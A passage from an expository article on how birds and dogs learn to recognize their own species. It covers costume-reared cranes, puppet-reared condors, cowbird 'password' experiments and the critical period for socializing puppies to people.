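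Preventing hand-raised birds from courting people begins before they hatch. Mental Floss' *The Quest to Save the Whooping Crane* reports that captive sandhill cranes look after many of the eggs, so the chicks inside hear cranes. If the eggs are in an incubator instead, staff can play recorded calls. Ducklings' preference for their mother's call depends partly on what they hear in the egg, and crane chicks probably learn something then too.

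Once the chick hatches, anyone who goes near it wears a loose crane costume and nobody talks in the rearing area, because a newly hatched crane will attach itself to whoever looks after it. The chick hears recorded brood calls instead of speech, and its carers also learn to imitate the calls. Foxfeather Zenkova, who rehabilitates wild birds in Minnesota and was rearing an orphaned sandhill crane in 2026, said that chicks "stick like glue" to their parents and can become attached to people surprisingly quickly (Baisas, 2026, *Costumed ‘Ugly Mom’ helps orphaned sandhill cranes*).

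A crane chick has to be shown what to eat. The carer does this with a hand hidden in a puppet or a stuffed crane's head, so that the chick associates food with a crane's bill. A heat lamp above a stuffed adult in a brooding posture keeps the chick warm. Chicks of other species are drawn to heads and necks without any training, so the head is probably the most important part of the disguise.

A person in a white sheet with a puppet on one arm looks little like a crane, so keepers pen live adult cranes next to the chicks from an early age. The adults are there to show the chicks what their future companions and mates look like. They may matter more than the costume, which only prevents the chicks from imprinting on people.

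Young cranes attack and can kill one another, so keepers usually start each chick in its own pen and bring the birds together when they are older. Some keepers have instead reared several chicks together from the start without wearing costumes, giving them plenty of food and exercise to reduce the fighting. Lewis notes that people assumed these birds would court their own species, but nobody had confirmed it.

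Before release, costumed carers lead the young cranes around a marsh so that the birds learn to find food there. The cranes then spend some weeks in a pen at the release site, ideally with wild cranes nearby to join. Throughout, the only people they see without a costume are those doing something unpleasant, such as a medical examination.

The earliest sign of failure is a young bird that walks up to undisguised people. The first five cranes that Horwich released did this even though costumed keepers had raised them, so the staff chased them, yelled at them and examined them without costumes. Within a month the birds were regularly with wild cranes, and four of the five migrated and came back the next spring. Tameness is different from preferring humans as mates. Six of the group-reared kakapo let people come close but stay at arm's length, and would count as failures only if tameness were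 the test. The more serious signs appear years later, when a bird dances for its keepers or, like Walnut, attacks suitors of its own species.

### Survival

Lewis reviewed releases of captive-reared cranes in North America up to 1998. The table shows how many birds from some of these releases were alive about a year later.

| Birds released | Reared by | Type of release | Alive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
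| 14 sandhill cranes, Florida, 1970s | People without costumes | Straight into the wild | None |
| 11 sandhill cranes, Idaho, 1980 | Cranes | Straight into the wild | At least 1 |
| 27 sandhill cranes, Florida, 1986–87 | Cranes | After 4–6 weeks in a pen | 56% |
| 38 sandhill cranes, Michigan, 1988–90 | People in costumes | From a pen on the marsh where they grew up | At least 84% |
| 132 sandhill cranes, Mississippi, 1989–92 | Cranes or people in costumes | After about a month in a pen | 80% |
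| Whooping cranes, Florida, 1993–95 | Cranes or people in costumes | After 2–4 weeks in a pen | 32–47%, depending on the year |

The difference between the first and fourth rows doesn't show that costumes improve survival, because the birds in the first row also had no time to get used to the release site. Birds reared by cranes did almost as badly when released in the same way. The Mississippi project is the only one in the table that compared the two kinds of rearing at the same site. Costume-reared birds survived slightly better there than crane-reared birds, though the difference could have been chance.

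Groups that included both costume-reared cranes and cranes raised by captive cranes did better than groups of only one kind. Lewis suggests that captive cranes and the chicks they raise get used to vehicles and undisguised people. Costume-reared birds are warier, and the others may copy them after release.

Bobcats caused most of the deaths among the whooping cranes released in Florida. Many of the cranes roosted on dry ground or in thick vegetation, where a bobcat could easily reach them. Keepers responded by putting standing water in the rearing pens and mowing the plants, and survival improved. In May 1998, 60 of the 151 released birds (40 per cent) were alive. The roosting problem had little to do with which species the birds would court, because a crane can be imprinted on cranes and still not know where to roost safely.

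### Pairing and breeding

The first question for costume rearing was whether the birds would pair with their own species, because the birds at Grays Lake had not. In *Breeding Behavior of Isolation-Reared Sandhill Cranes*, Duan and Bookhout followed up the 38 cranes released in Michigan. In 1992 and 1993 they found 17 of them, 11 males and 6 females, but could monitor only six, all males, because most of the radio transmitters had stopped working. All six had paired with wild females. Four nested in 1993 and shared the incubation much as wild males do. None of the three chicks that hatched lived longer than about a week, though these were all first nests and one chick drowned in a storm.

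Duan and Bookhout contrast these males with the cross-fostered whooping cranes at Grays Lake. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the fostered males there were also eager to pair with females of their own species when they had the chance. It was the fostered females that failed, and Duan and Bookhout acknowledge that costume-reared females still needed study.

The Mississippi flock provides some indirect evidence. Between 1965 and 1986 it had three to eight nesting pairs a year. By 1997 it had 20 pairs, which hatched 18 chicks, and more than 80 per cent of the birds came from captivity. The flock could hardly have bred this much if its captive-reared females generally refused to pair with cranes. But cranes had reared many of the birds, and Lewis's nest counts do not separate these from the others.

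Whooping cranes took longer to breed. Five young pairs in Florida built nests in 1998 but laid no eggs. Biologists later started two more flocks, one that migrates through the eastern United States and another that stays in Louisiana all year. Wild chicks first fledged in these flocks in 2006 and 2016, respectively, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Into The Wild*. So the birds do pair with their own species and can raise young.

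### The end of aircraft-led migration

Cranes learn their migration route from their parents, but the birds in the new eastern flock had no parents to follow, so costumed carers trained them to follow an ultralight aircraft. In a trial with sandhill cranes, 10 of the 11 birds returned to their summer grounds without help the next spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hand for the Whooping Crane*. The first whooping cranes led by an aircraft flew from Wisconsin to the Gulf coast of Florida in 2001.

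The flights taught the birds the route, but the birds rarely raised young. KPBS (2016) reported that fewer than one in ten breeding pairs raised a chick that lived past four months. The biologist Sarah Converse thought something was wrong with the birds' behavior. They might not have sat on their eggs long enough, or might not have known how to protect their chicks. WGBH's *To make a wild comeback cranes need more than flying lessons* (2016) explains that the team stopped the flights because they required too much contact between chicks and people, and probably left the chicks too little time with adult cranes.

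By then the eastern cranes were courting cranes, so costume rearing had solved the problem it was designed for. But the birds may have missed whatever a chick learns about being a parent from having one. This is plausible but hard to show, because the cranes also nested in a part of Wisconsin where swarms of black flies drive incubating cranes off their nests. Managers have taken eggs from early nests so that the pairs would lay again once the flies had gone. If the later nests do much better, it becomes harder to blame costume rearing.

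The programme has since moved towards having captive cranes rear the chicks. Sadowski, Olsen and McPhee (2018), in *Effects of rearing environment on behavior of captive-reared whooping cranes*, watched costume-reared and crane-reared chicks for five minutes twice a day, and for ten minutes whenever they entered a new place. Costume-reared chicks stood still more than crane-reared ones did. It isn't clear whether this matters, and Sadowski and colleagues call for research on whether rearing has lasting effects on behaviour after release and on breeding success. A practical drawback of using cranes is that a pair typically raises only one chick at a time.

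To find out whether being raised by costumed keepers makes cranes worse parents, biologists would have to release costume-reared and parent-reared birds at the same sites and count the chicks each group raises over several years. This would be slow because whooping cranes take about five years to start breeding and the flocks are small.

### California condors

Keepers of California condors had a similar problem with tameness. Biologists caught the last wild bird in 1987, when only 27 condors were left, and zoos raised many of the chicks with hand puppets shaped like an adult condor's head. Pairs lay a single egg but often lay another if keepers remove it, so with puppets the zoos could raise more chicks than the parents could have.

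Condor releases began in 1992. Some of the young birds perched on power poles and were drawn to buildings and people, although they had hardly seen a person while growing up. A puppet can feed a chick but can't discipline it, and these birds had been released in groups with no adults. Zoos later housed young condors with adult mentors before release, and trained them to avoid power poles using dummy poles that gave a mild shock.

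Captive-reared condors have since paired with one another, and in 2003 a chick that had hatched in the wild fledged in Arizona. As with the cranes, the lasting difficulties were not about courtship. The main cause of death is lead poisoning from bullet fragments in the carcasses that condors eat. A condor's upbringing can't protect it from that, so survival figures are a poor measure of how well puppet-rearing works.

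### Ibises that know their carers' faces

The northern bald ibis disappeared from central Europe more than 400 years ago. The Waldrappteam, which is bringing it back, deliberately bonds chicks to people. Move the Needle's *How humans teach northern bald ibises to migrate* (2026) describes how two carers take over very young zoo-born chicks and spend their days feeding and tending them. The carers wear yellow so the birds can recognize them from a distance, and leave their faces uncovered. Other people stay away so that the chicks become attached to these two and not to people in general. When the birds can fly, one carer sits behind the pilot of an ultralight aircraft and the flock follows.

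The team released 162 birds in this way between 2014 and 2019. Its original route crossed the Alps to Tuscany, but warmer autumns now delay the birds' departure until the rising air they need for the crossing is too weak, so in 2023 the team began leading birds to Spain. In 2026, 15 birds stopped in Catalonia and another 15 reached Andalusia by 2 October, travelling part of the way by road. One morning in September, eight of the birds turned back after take-off, and the aircraft had to go back too.

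Ibises raised by people in this project have been breeding with one another in colonies north of the Alps since the early 2010s, which suggests that a visible human carer isn't enough to make a bird court people. Breeding doesn't prove that they prefer ibises, since Portielje's bittern also raised several broods. Ruling out a preference for people would require letting ibises that are ready to breed choose between a potential mate and a former carer. But an ibis in a wild colony rarely meets the people who raised it, whereas the bittern's keeper stayed at the zoo.

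These birds are likely to court ibises because, unlike Sirocco and Tex, they grow up in a flock of their own species. They also live among ibises for about two years between release and breeding, so their first courtship is almost certain to be with another ibis. In zebra finches, first courtship can settle or change an early preference. The hand-raised greylags in the Austrian flock similarly stayed confident around people but joined the other geese. Together, the ibises and the kakapo suggest that growing up with its own kind does more to keep a bird from courting people than never seeing a human face, though no one has compared the two in the same species.

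Costumes would still be useful for a bird that must avoid people to survive. Illegal hunting and electrocution are among the main dangers to the ibises. A study of the population from 2008 to 2019 found that it could not yet sustain itself without further releases and better protection. The Andalusian group of 2026 was due for release in the winter, and most of them will not return north to breed until 2028.

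## How cuckoos and cowbirds recognize their own kind

The common cuckoo is one of about a hundred bird species that never raise their own young, known as obligate brood parasites. Brown-headed cowbirds, which are North American songbirds, hatch in the nests of more than 100 other species. Yet young cowbirds join flocks of cowbirds within weeks of becoming independent and later breed with them. If they learned from their foster parents whom to court, as Immelmann's zebra finches did, a cowbird raised by warblers would court warblers, and cowbirds would soon die out.

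Göth and Hauber (2004), in *Ecological approaches to species recognition in birds*, review how cuckoos, cowbirds and other brood parasites might recognize their own species after being raised by another. One obligate parasite, the black-headed duck of South America, largely avoids the problem because its ducklings leave the coots or gulls that hatched them almost at once. The others hatch helpless and need weeks of feeding, yet somehow don't form a lasting preference for their foster parents. Mark Hauber, who has hand-reared many cowbirds, told The New York Times that "they start hating you at some point" (*How a parasitic bird with no parents learns what species it is*, 2025).

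### The chatter call as a password

In 2001 Hauber and two colleagues proposed that a young parasite innately responds to one signal that only its own species makes. Hearing or seeing this "password" would prompt the young bird to learn the plumage, song and other traits of whoever produced it. For cowbirds, they suggested the chatter call, a fast rattle that females make often and males only occasionally. It is a good candidate because it sounds the same everywhere and develops normally in birds that have never heard it. Male song, by contrast, varies by region, and young males adjust theirs to match the males around them.

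Hauber's team found that six-day-old cowbirds begged more often in response to recordings of cowbird chatter than to other bird sounds. Fledglings approached a loudspeaker playing chatter more readily than one playing another species' calls. This attraction resembles that of newly hatched chicks to heads and necks, but it works through hearing.

Crudele, Reboreda and Fiorini (2022), in *Preferential Begging Responses of Shiny Cowbirds to the Conspecific Chatter Call*, repeated the nestling test in Argentina with the shiny cowbird, a related species with more than 250 known hosts. They took six-day-old cowbird chicks from mockingbird and house wren nests, fed them, waited 40 minutes and played each chick three recordings. The table shows how many chicks begged in response to each recording.

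| Chicks | Cowbird chatter | Host's call | Call of an unrelated finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cowbirds reared by mockingbirds | 76% | 7% | 0% |
| 26 cowbirds reared by wrens | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| 23 house wrens | 17% | 48% | 0% |
| 26 mockingbirds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The wren nests make a better comparison than the mockingbird nests in the top row, although the top row looks the most impressive. Mockingbirds arrive at the nest silently, so their chicks have no reason to beg at a mockingbird's call. In the wren nests, the same parents raised both cowbirds and wrens, and the two responded about equally to the wren's call, but the cowbirds were far more likely to beg at chatter than the wrens were.

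Even this doesn't prove that the response is unlearned. A female cowbird may have chattered near the nest, or the call may resemble the chick's own begging. Begging is also a request for food, so a chick could beg at a sound without later wanting the company of the bird that makes it. On this last point, Crudele and colleagues mention preliminary results in which young shiny cowbirds came to prefer whichever model bird the experimenters had paired with chatter, even a model of another species. If these results hold up, they match the password hypothesis's prediction almost exactly.

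The best evidence so far that chatter prompts learning is an experiment on brown-headed cowbirds by Matthew Louder, Hauber and colleagues, *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds* (2019). They used canary song so that no inborn response to cowbird song could affect the result. Hand-reared males aged 70 to 80 days heard a canary song followed by either chatter or the coo of a mourning dove. The males that heard chatter developed songs that were more structured and more like a canary's, and some of them included canary whistles, though Louder told Inside Science that no canary would be fooled (*Birds Raised by Other Species Use ‘Password’ to Recognize Their Own Kind*, 2019). The dove coo had much less effect, so pairing the song with just any bird call was not enough.

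Female cowbirds don't sing, and the ones in this experiment were too young to show a preference for a mate, so the researchers looked for signs of song memory in their brains. They played each female two canary songs, one always with chatter and the other always with the coo, and later measured gene activity in her brain when she heard one of them again. Lutz writes in *Signature call in cowbirds is the password that unlocks song learning* that the song paired with chatter produced a pattern typical of a familiar sound, while the other produced a pattern typical of a new one. This suggests that the females remembered only the song paired with chatter, though the evidence is indirect. The experiment supports the password hypothesis for song but doesn't show whether it applies to mate choice, because nobody tested whether the birds would court canaries.

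Birds that raise their own young can respond similarly. Crudele and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers swapped embryos between the nests of collared and pied flycatchers. The nestlings still responded more to their own species' song. In collared flycatchers, the response seems to depend on an alarm call at the start of the song. The ancestors of today's parasites may therefore have had something like a password before they began laying in other birds' nests.

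### Comparing other birds with its own feathers

A young cowbird can learn from its own appearance even when no other cowbirds are around. If it remembers what its feathers look like, it can seek out birds with similar ones. Richard Dawkins called this kind of self-comparison the "armpit effect", because an animal might do the same with its own smell.

In *Self-referent phenotype matching in a brood parasite*, Hauber, Sherman and Paprika tested the idea by changing the birds' colour. They took 21 cowbird nestlings from the nests of sparrows and phoebes, raised them by hand and kept them out of sight of other birds. As the feathers grew in, the researchers blackened 14 of the birds with a marker pen and marked the other seven only under the wings, which left their appearance unchanged. In six tests at about two months old, each bird could choose between two adult female cowbirds, one blackened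 and one her normal brown.

The birds showed no preference for their own colour by the usual measure. They spent 44 per cent of their time near the matching female, which is not statistically different from half. But this share rose by 12 percentage points between the first three tests and the last three. That implies a rise from about 38 per cent to about 50 per cent, so on average the birds went from mild avoidance to indifference.

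That average may understate the effect. Two-thirds of the birds had been blackened, so if all young cowbirds are a little wary of black females, the overall figure will fall below half. It is fairer to compare the blackened birds with the others, and over the course of the tests the blackened birds shifted more towards black females. Hauber and colleagues trust the later tests more, because by then the birds were used to the room and to adult cowbirds. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than popular accounts suggest. All About Birds (*If brown headed cowbirds are reared by other species*), for example, reports without qualification that marked birds preferred adults with the same markings.

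If the effect is real, it is the closest thing to self-classification in any of the bird experiments, but it doesn't require a cowbird to think of itself as a cowbird. A bird that has seen few feathers other than its own might just be drawn to a familiar colour, without knowing that the colour is its own.

Self-comparison can't explain how every parasite recognizes its own kind either. Young screaming cowbirds, a South American species, look almost exactly like the young of their baywing hosts, so a screaming cowbird that looked for birds resembling itself could easily end up with baywings.

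### Nights away from the host

Another possibility is that young cowbirds do most of their learning after leaving their foster parents. Biologists had suspected that adult cowbirds might lead the young away. Louder, Ward and colleagues tested this idea in Illinois in *Out on their own* (2015). The Wire Science reports that they fitted radio transmitters to 15 fledglings and 15 adult females found near the nests. At first Louder followed one fledgling at a time on foot and went home at sunset, assuming it would stay put. Michael Ward then built an automatic tracking system that worked all night.

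According to Northern Woodlands, the cowbird fledglings began leaving the territory of their prothonotary warbler hosts at dusk when they were about 20 to 30 days old. They roosted alone, sometimes more than a mile away, and came back in the morning to be fed. Eventually they stopped coming back. They left without any adult cowbird to lead them.

*Juvenile cowbirds sneak out at night, study finds* (Illinois News Bureau) suggests that spending nights away from their hosts helps young cowbirds avoid imprinting on them. The nights away are unlikely to be enough on their own, because the fledglings still spent their days with the warblers. Male zebra finches have usually learned what a mate looks like by 20 days of age, when they are younger than most of these cowbirds were on their first night away. If cowbirds learned on the same schedule, they would leave too late. Either they learn about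 mates later than zebra finches do, or they imprint only weakly on their hosts in any case. Keeping some fledglings with their hosts overnight and seeing whom they court as adults would test how much the nights away matter.

It is also unclear how the young birds find a flock. In *DNA fingerprint similarity between female and juvenile brown-headed cowbirds trapped together*, Hahn and Fleischer (1995) reported on 36 groups of females and juveniles caught together. Some of the birds were probably related, which raised the possibility that mothers find their young again. Mac Chamberlain, an ornithologist at the University of Illinois, looked for evidence of this over three summers and found none, although The New York Times notes that his sample was small. The juveniles were much more likely to be with adult females than with adult males. This fits the password hypothesis, since the chatter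 comes mainly from females.

A young cowbird may not need to recognize its own kind at first, because a juvenile that stayed with whichever birds tolerated it would tend to end up among cowbirds. Many hosts attack adult female cowbirds, and juveniles look much like these females. Göth and Hauber describe an experiment in which adult cowbirds approached young cowbirds more than the young of other species. In another, juveniles reared in isolation spent more time with female cowbirds, which pecked them less than adults of a host species did.

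Great spotted cuckoos, which magpies often rear, seem to depend more than cowbirds on early contact with their own species. Adult cuckoos sometimes visit the nests, and some nests contain more than one cuckoo chick. In an area without adult cuckoos, chicks raised as the only cuckoo in the nest were less likely to join other young cuckoos after fledging than chicks raised with another cuckoo. In cowbirds, early contact with other cowbirds made no such difference. Early contact is less able to explain recognition in the common cuckoo, because the chick pushes its foster siblings out of the nest. Göth and Hauber consider the role of learning in cuckoos largely unknown.

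### Cowbirds that courted canaries

The company cowbirds keep when young affects whom they court, so they don't have a complete inborn picture of their own species. In a 1995 study, Todd Freeberg, Andrew King and Meredith West housed young male cowbirds with canaries instead of other cowbirds over their first winter. By the end of the winter, the males were singing canary-like songs and courting the canaries.

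So cowbirds, like zebra finches, can learn to court another species, but they do so later. These males had already left their foster parents, and at that age a wild cowbird would be in a flock of cowbirds. This is good evidence for delayed learning. It also shows that neither a password nor self-comparison guarantees that cowbirds will court their own species. The males could see their own feathers throughout, but presumably heard no chatter from adult females.

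A male cowbird needs a flock for more than choosing the right species. Even if he recognizes female cowbirds without any help, he has to learn from other males how to court without provoking them. West and King found that males reared without other birds sang songs that females liked about twice as much as normal ones. But when the researchers put these males in aviaries with wild-caught cowbirds, the wild males attacked them as soon as they tried to sing, and often killed them.

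Indigobirds, African finches that lay in the nests of other finches, do learn from their hosts. Göth and Hauber report work by Robert and Laura Payne showing that a young male memorizes his foster parents' song and includes imitations of it in his own. A female prefers males that imitate the song of the species that reared her. This preference helps lead her to a mate of her own species, but she must need another cue as well, because males of the host species sing the same song.

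### Redheads raised by canvasbacks

The redhead, a North American duck, is a part-time brood parasite. Females raise their own broods, but in good years they also lay extra eggs in other ducks' nests, and in poor years they may lay only in other ducks' nests. In one 12-year study, they laid in 57 per cent of the nests of canvasbacks, a related duck, and left an average of about three eggs in each. One would expect redheads to have evolved some protection against learning to recognize the wrong species as their own.

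In 2010, Michael Sorenson, Hauber and Scott Derrickson tested whether redheads, ducks that lay eggs in other species' nests, are protected from imprinting on the species that raises them. The biology blog Denim and Tweed (*The kids aren't all right*) describes how they put newly hatched male redheads into canvasback broods and newly hatched male canvasbacks into redhead broods. Other males grew up with their own species for comparison. As adults, the fostered males met females of both species. They preferred the company of females of their foster species and directed almost all their courtship at them, and many formed pairs with them. The redheads were no better protected than the canvasbacks, which don't lay in other species' nests.

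Mixed pairs are much rarer in the wild, and it isn't clear why. According to Ducks Unlimited (*Understanding Waterfowl*), Mark Mattson, a graduate student in the 1970s, found that young redheads imprint on sound later than might be expected. Imprinting late would give them a chance to hear other redheads, but it didn't keep Sorenson's males from courting canvasbacks. Wild redheads often have redhead siblings in the same canvasback brood, which may help, as having siblings of their own species seemed to help some zebra finches. Wild females also have more males to choose from, and may reject those of the wrong species.

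*Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* suggests collecting a good sample of redhead–canvasback hybrids to see whether imprinting leads to mixed pairs in nature. If redhead males that grew up with canvasbacks are the main cause of these hybrids, most should have a redhead father and a canvasback mother.

Redheads can apparently survive with this weakness because some of them grow up with redhead mothers, and the others only sometimes choose the wrong mate. Obligate parasites never raise their own young, so they have no such mother-raised birds to rely on. The redhead experiment shows that a species can lay many of its eggs in other birds' nests without evolving the protection that cowbirds have.

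### Chicks that hatch without parents

Megapodes must also recognize their own species without being raised by it, but they have no foster parents. The 22 species bury their eggs in mounds of rotting vegetation or in warm ground and don't look after the young. An Australian brush-turkey chick takes an average of 40 hours to dig itself out, then disappears into dense vegetation. It may not meet another brush-turkey for some time, and the age at which it does is unpredictable, so imprinting on the first suitable thing it saw would be a poor way to learn its species.

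Göth and Hauber report that brush-turkey hatchlings don't seem to imprint under conditions that work for chickens. In a circular runway, domestic chicks followed a moving ball, but brush-turkey chicks did not. Two-day-old brush-turkeys that had never met another bird behaved socially as soon as they were put with other chicks. In an aviary of 76 square metres, they typically fed about 10 centimetres apart. In the wild, observers found chicks with another chick in only 6 per cent of 166 sightings, and never with a quail or any other species.

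To find out what attracts the chicks, Ann Göth and Christopher Evans built robots from the skins of chicks that had died naturally and the motors of remote-controlled cars. Live chicks preferred a robot that pecked at the ground to one that moved its head from side to side or one that stood still. They spent less time near a pecking robot when a filter removed ultraviolet or other short-wavelength light from its plumage. Removing longer wavelengths made no significant difference.

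The chicks had never met another bird, so they can't have learned these preferences from other birds. They could still have learned something from their own plumage, and a pecking bird may attract them mainly because it has found food. More importantly, all the robots looked like brush-turkeys. Göth and Hauber propose offering chicks a choice between a brush-turkey and an orange-footed megapode, which looks and behaves much the same and lives in some of the same forests. Without that test, the experiments show that a bird can be social without any upbringing, but not that it can pick out its own species. They also don't show how an adult brush-turkey recognizes a mate.

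### What evolution had to supply

A few simple behaviors could be enough for a young cowbird to find its own kind, without a complete inborn picture of the species. The canary experiment counts against such a picture, and the cowbird's regional songs would be hard to inherit in any case. Göth and Hauber suggest that a young cowbird approaches birds that chatter, stays because adult cowbirds tolerate it, uses its own appearance to decide which birds to keep close to, and learns song and courtship from the flock. Some of these steps can make up for others. Flocks with cowbirds often include red-winged blackbirds, for example, so a bird that has followed the chatter may still need plumage to find the right companions.

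A zebra finch can safely learn about mates in the nest because its parents are zebra finches, but a cowbird has to remain able to learn until it has left its hosts, or at least give more weight to what it learns later. Nobody has followed cowbirds from their first response to chatter through to their choice of a mate, so it isn't known how much each part of this process contributes.

A species that raises its own young may also have some of these responses, as the flycatchers do, but it has much less need to keep its young from learning about mates from whoever feeds them. Whooping cranes are such a species, and those at Grays Lake spent their first months with sandhill cranes, at an age when a crane normally learns from its parents.

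## Socializing puppies and wolf pups to people

A puppy can accept another species without being separated from its own. Most pet dogs spend about their first eight weeks with their mother and littermates, meet people during the same weeks, and grow up at ease with both. The people do have to appear early enough. In *Critical period in the social development of dogs*, Freedman, King and Elliot (1961) tested how early by raising puppies that saw no people.

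### One week with people

Researchers put eight litters, five of cocker spaniels and three of beagles, in fenced one-acre fields with their mothers, and passed food and water through openings in the fence. According to CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior*, 29 of the pups came indoors for a single week, starting at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age. People played with and cared for them in three half-hour sessions a day, about ten hours in all, and returned them to the field at the end of the week. Five other pups, the controls, stayed outside until they were 14 weeks old.

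During the indoor week, each pup also spent ten minutes a day with a person who stayed passive. The older the pup was, the longer it took to approach the person.

| Age at start of the week | Response to a passive person |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Too immature to do much |
| 3 weeks | Pawed, climbed on and mouthed the person for most of the ten minutes |
| 5 weeks | Wary at first, playing by the end of the first session |
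| 7 weeks | Frightened for about two days, then played |
| 9 weeks | Frightened for about three days, then played |

At 14 weeks, all the pups came indoors for two weeks of tests and daily contact with people. By the end, only the controls still scored significantly lower when handled. Pups that had spent their week indoors at 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age were also easier to lead on a leash than the controls. In the last test, the pups wore a harness while people coaxed and threatened them, startled them with a loud noise and gave them mild shocks. The controls froze more, tensed their muscles more and had faster heartbeats than the pups that had come indoors at 7 weeks.

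Freedman and colleagues concluded that a dog with no human contact before 14 weeks could not form a normal relationship with people afterwards. Traidogvice's *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016) quotes their estimate of the critical period, from 2½ weeks to somewhere between 9 and 13, with the seventh week the best. The upper limit is vague because no pup had its first contact between 10 and 14 weeks. The claim that 14 weeks is too late relies heavily on one control pup, which improved little after someone petted it every day for three more months. Traidogvice points out that unwanted petting can make a frightened dog worse, and that a trainer today would use gradual exposure instead. The experiment is good evidence that ten hours of company at the right age makes a large difference a few weeks later, but much weaker evidence that a later start is hopeless.

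### What opens and closes the sensitive period

In their 1965 book, John Paul Scott and John Fuller, who studied several breeds at a laboratory in Maine, put the sensitive period at about 3 to 12 weeks. The review *Canine Socialisation* reports that these limits are still commonly accepted and that nobody could ethically repeat the isolation experiments behind them.

The socialization period seems to begin when a puppy's brain and senses are mature enough for it to interact with others. The veterinarian and ethologist Michael Fox measured brain activity in puppies and found that waking and sleeping patterns were clearly distinct by four weeks and fairly mature by five. In *The Dog* (1978), he writes that pups begin to form social bonds at three to four weeks.

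Fear ends the socialization period, or at least makes new bonds much harder to form, and it also helps to end imprinting in chicks. In Freedman's experiment, pups increasingly avoided people after five weeks, and Fox puts the main onset of fear at about eight weeks. But a nine-week-old pup that had never met a person was playing with one by the fourth day, so the early fear is easy to overcome if the person stays around.

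Pups that miss early exposure can fear unfamiliar objects as well as people. Fox let some pups explore an arena of unfamiliar objects for half an hour at 5, 8, 12 and 16 weeks, and these pups explored more each time. Littermates that first entered the arena at 12 or 16 weeks backed away or refused to leave the starting chamber, and many were rigid with fear. A dog that cowers from visitors may therefore have lacked early contact with people in particular, or with almost everything outside its kennel.

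The timing varies between breeds. Mary Morrow and colleagues (2015) found that Cavalier King Charles spaniel puppies started avoiding unfamiliar things later than German shepherd and Yorkshire terrier puppies did. Clinician's Brief's *Puppy & Kitten Socialization* puts the limit as late as 16 weeks for some breeds. The Merck Veterinary Manual warns against treating these limits as absolute, since genes and surroundings affect them.

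### Puppies raised with cats or sheep

A puppy in its sensitive period will accept other species as readily as people. In five trials, each with different animals, Fox placed a three-week-old Chihuahua in a litter of four-week-old kittens. At 12 weeks, the pups preferred the company of cats to that of their own littermates, which had grown up with dogs. The kittens raised with a pup were sociable towards unfamiliar dogs, whereas all but one of the cats that had never met a dog avoided them.

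The cat-reared pups also ignored their reflections, while puppies normally treat a mirror as another puppy. Fox took this to mean that the pups did not recognize their own species. But a pup that has seen only kittens since it was three weeks old may not find a dog's shape interesting, so its response to the mirror is evidence of which animals it prefers, not of which species it thinks it belongs to.

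Shepherds have used the same effect for centuries to make dogs guard sheep. Charles Darwin described the method after visiting Uruguay in 1833. The shepherd took a very young puppy from its mother, held a ewe for it to suckle three or four times a day, and made it a nest of wool in the sheep pen. He kept the puppy away from other dogs and from the family's children. The grown dog stayed with the flock and defended it. From the late 1970s, the American biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger placed hundreds of guard dogs on farms in the United States, where the pups also lived with sheep during their first months.

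Fox tested his pups at 12 weeks, before puberty, and Darwin noted that the shepherds usually castrated their dogs, so neither case shows whether such animals would court the species that reared them. But farmers breed from working guard dogs, so growing up among sheep does not generally stop a dog from mating with dogs. Most of these dogs spent their first weeks with their mother and littermates before they met sheep, so they are more like Immelmann's zebra finches that changed parents than like those reared by another species from the egg.

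Fox found some evidence that puppies can also come to prefer others with the same upbringing. He raised some pups with people only, some with both people and dogs, and some with each other. When he mixed them, the pups raised only with people stayed together, and the others also tended to stay with pups of their own background. These pups could still live with dogs, but they had become selective about which ones.

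### A schedule for puppies

Much of this work has to happen before the owner takes the puppy home, because the breeder has it for most of the sensitive period. The schedule below combines experimental findings with current veterinary advice. No experiment has compared the whole schedule with another.

| Age | What to do | A sign of too little contact |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 2 weeks | Leave the pup with its mother and handle it gently for a few minutes a day | None that is reliable yet |
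| 3 to 4 weeks | Have several people sit with the litter every day and let the pups climb on them | The pup ignores or avoids a quiet person |
| 5 to 8 weeks | Give each pup daily play with people, including some it hasn't met, and add new floors, sounds and objects | It is still wary after a whole session |
| 8 to 12 weeks | Continue in the new home, with short car rides, visitors and gradual introductions to other pets | It is still hiding from a patient visitor after two or three days |
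| 3 to 6 months | Keep up regular meetings with strangers and unfamiliar dogs | It becomes shy of people it used to greet |

The signs for 5 to 12 weeks come from Freedman's pups, which had never seen a person before. A puppy from an ordinary household should warm up to people faster than they did, so one that takes longer either has had very little contact or is unusually timid. Either way, it needs more time with people who let it approach, and a frightened pup needs distance from whatever frightens it.

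Small amounts of contact seem to help. Freedman's pups had 90 minutes a day for one week. Helen Vaterlaws-Whiteside and Amandine Hartmann (2017) gave some guide-dog puppies an extra 5 to 15 minutes of individual attention a day until they were six weeks old. These puppies did better than the others in tests at six weeks, and at eight months their carers reported that they were less anxious. All the puppies were also getting a guide-dog charity's normal care, so 15 minutes a day would probably not be enough by itself.

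The best evidence on how puppies behave with cats is a survey of the owners of 4,678 puppies, summarized in The Veterinarian's *Introducing a puppy to existing household cat(s)*. Of the 1,211 puppies that had met the household cat, only 7.3 per cent showed only desirable behaviour towards it, and nearly half chased it. Puppies did better if they had met the cat gradually and before 12 weeks of age. This may be partly because owners who take such care also train their dogs better in other ways, but the result fits Fox's experiment.

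The effects of early contact can wear off. Fox reports that well-socialized pups moved to kennels at three or four months were shy of strangers, and often of their own caretakers, by six to eight months. Scott and a colleague had similarly noticed in 1959 that guide-dog puppies kept in kennels longer were more likely to fail their training. These findings are the main reason for the last row of the table.

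Newer work also supports continuing socialization past 12 weeks. The 2026 review *Developmental programming in dogs* adds a late socialization phase that lasts until about six months, and notes that the brain keeps maturing until at least 36 weeks. In *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* (2025), dogs that had bad experiences in their first six months were on average more fearful and aggressive than dogs that had them later. An earlier study of guide dogs, *Aspects of Juvenile and Adolescent Environment Predict Aggression and Fear*, also linked experiences after 12 weeks to behaviour at a year old. None of these studies assigned puppies to different treatments, and a nervous puppy may be more likely both to have frightening experiences and to grow into a nervous dog.

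### How to raise a wolf pup

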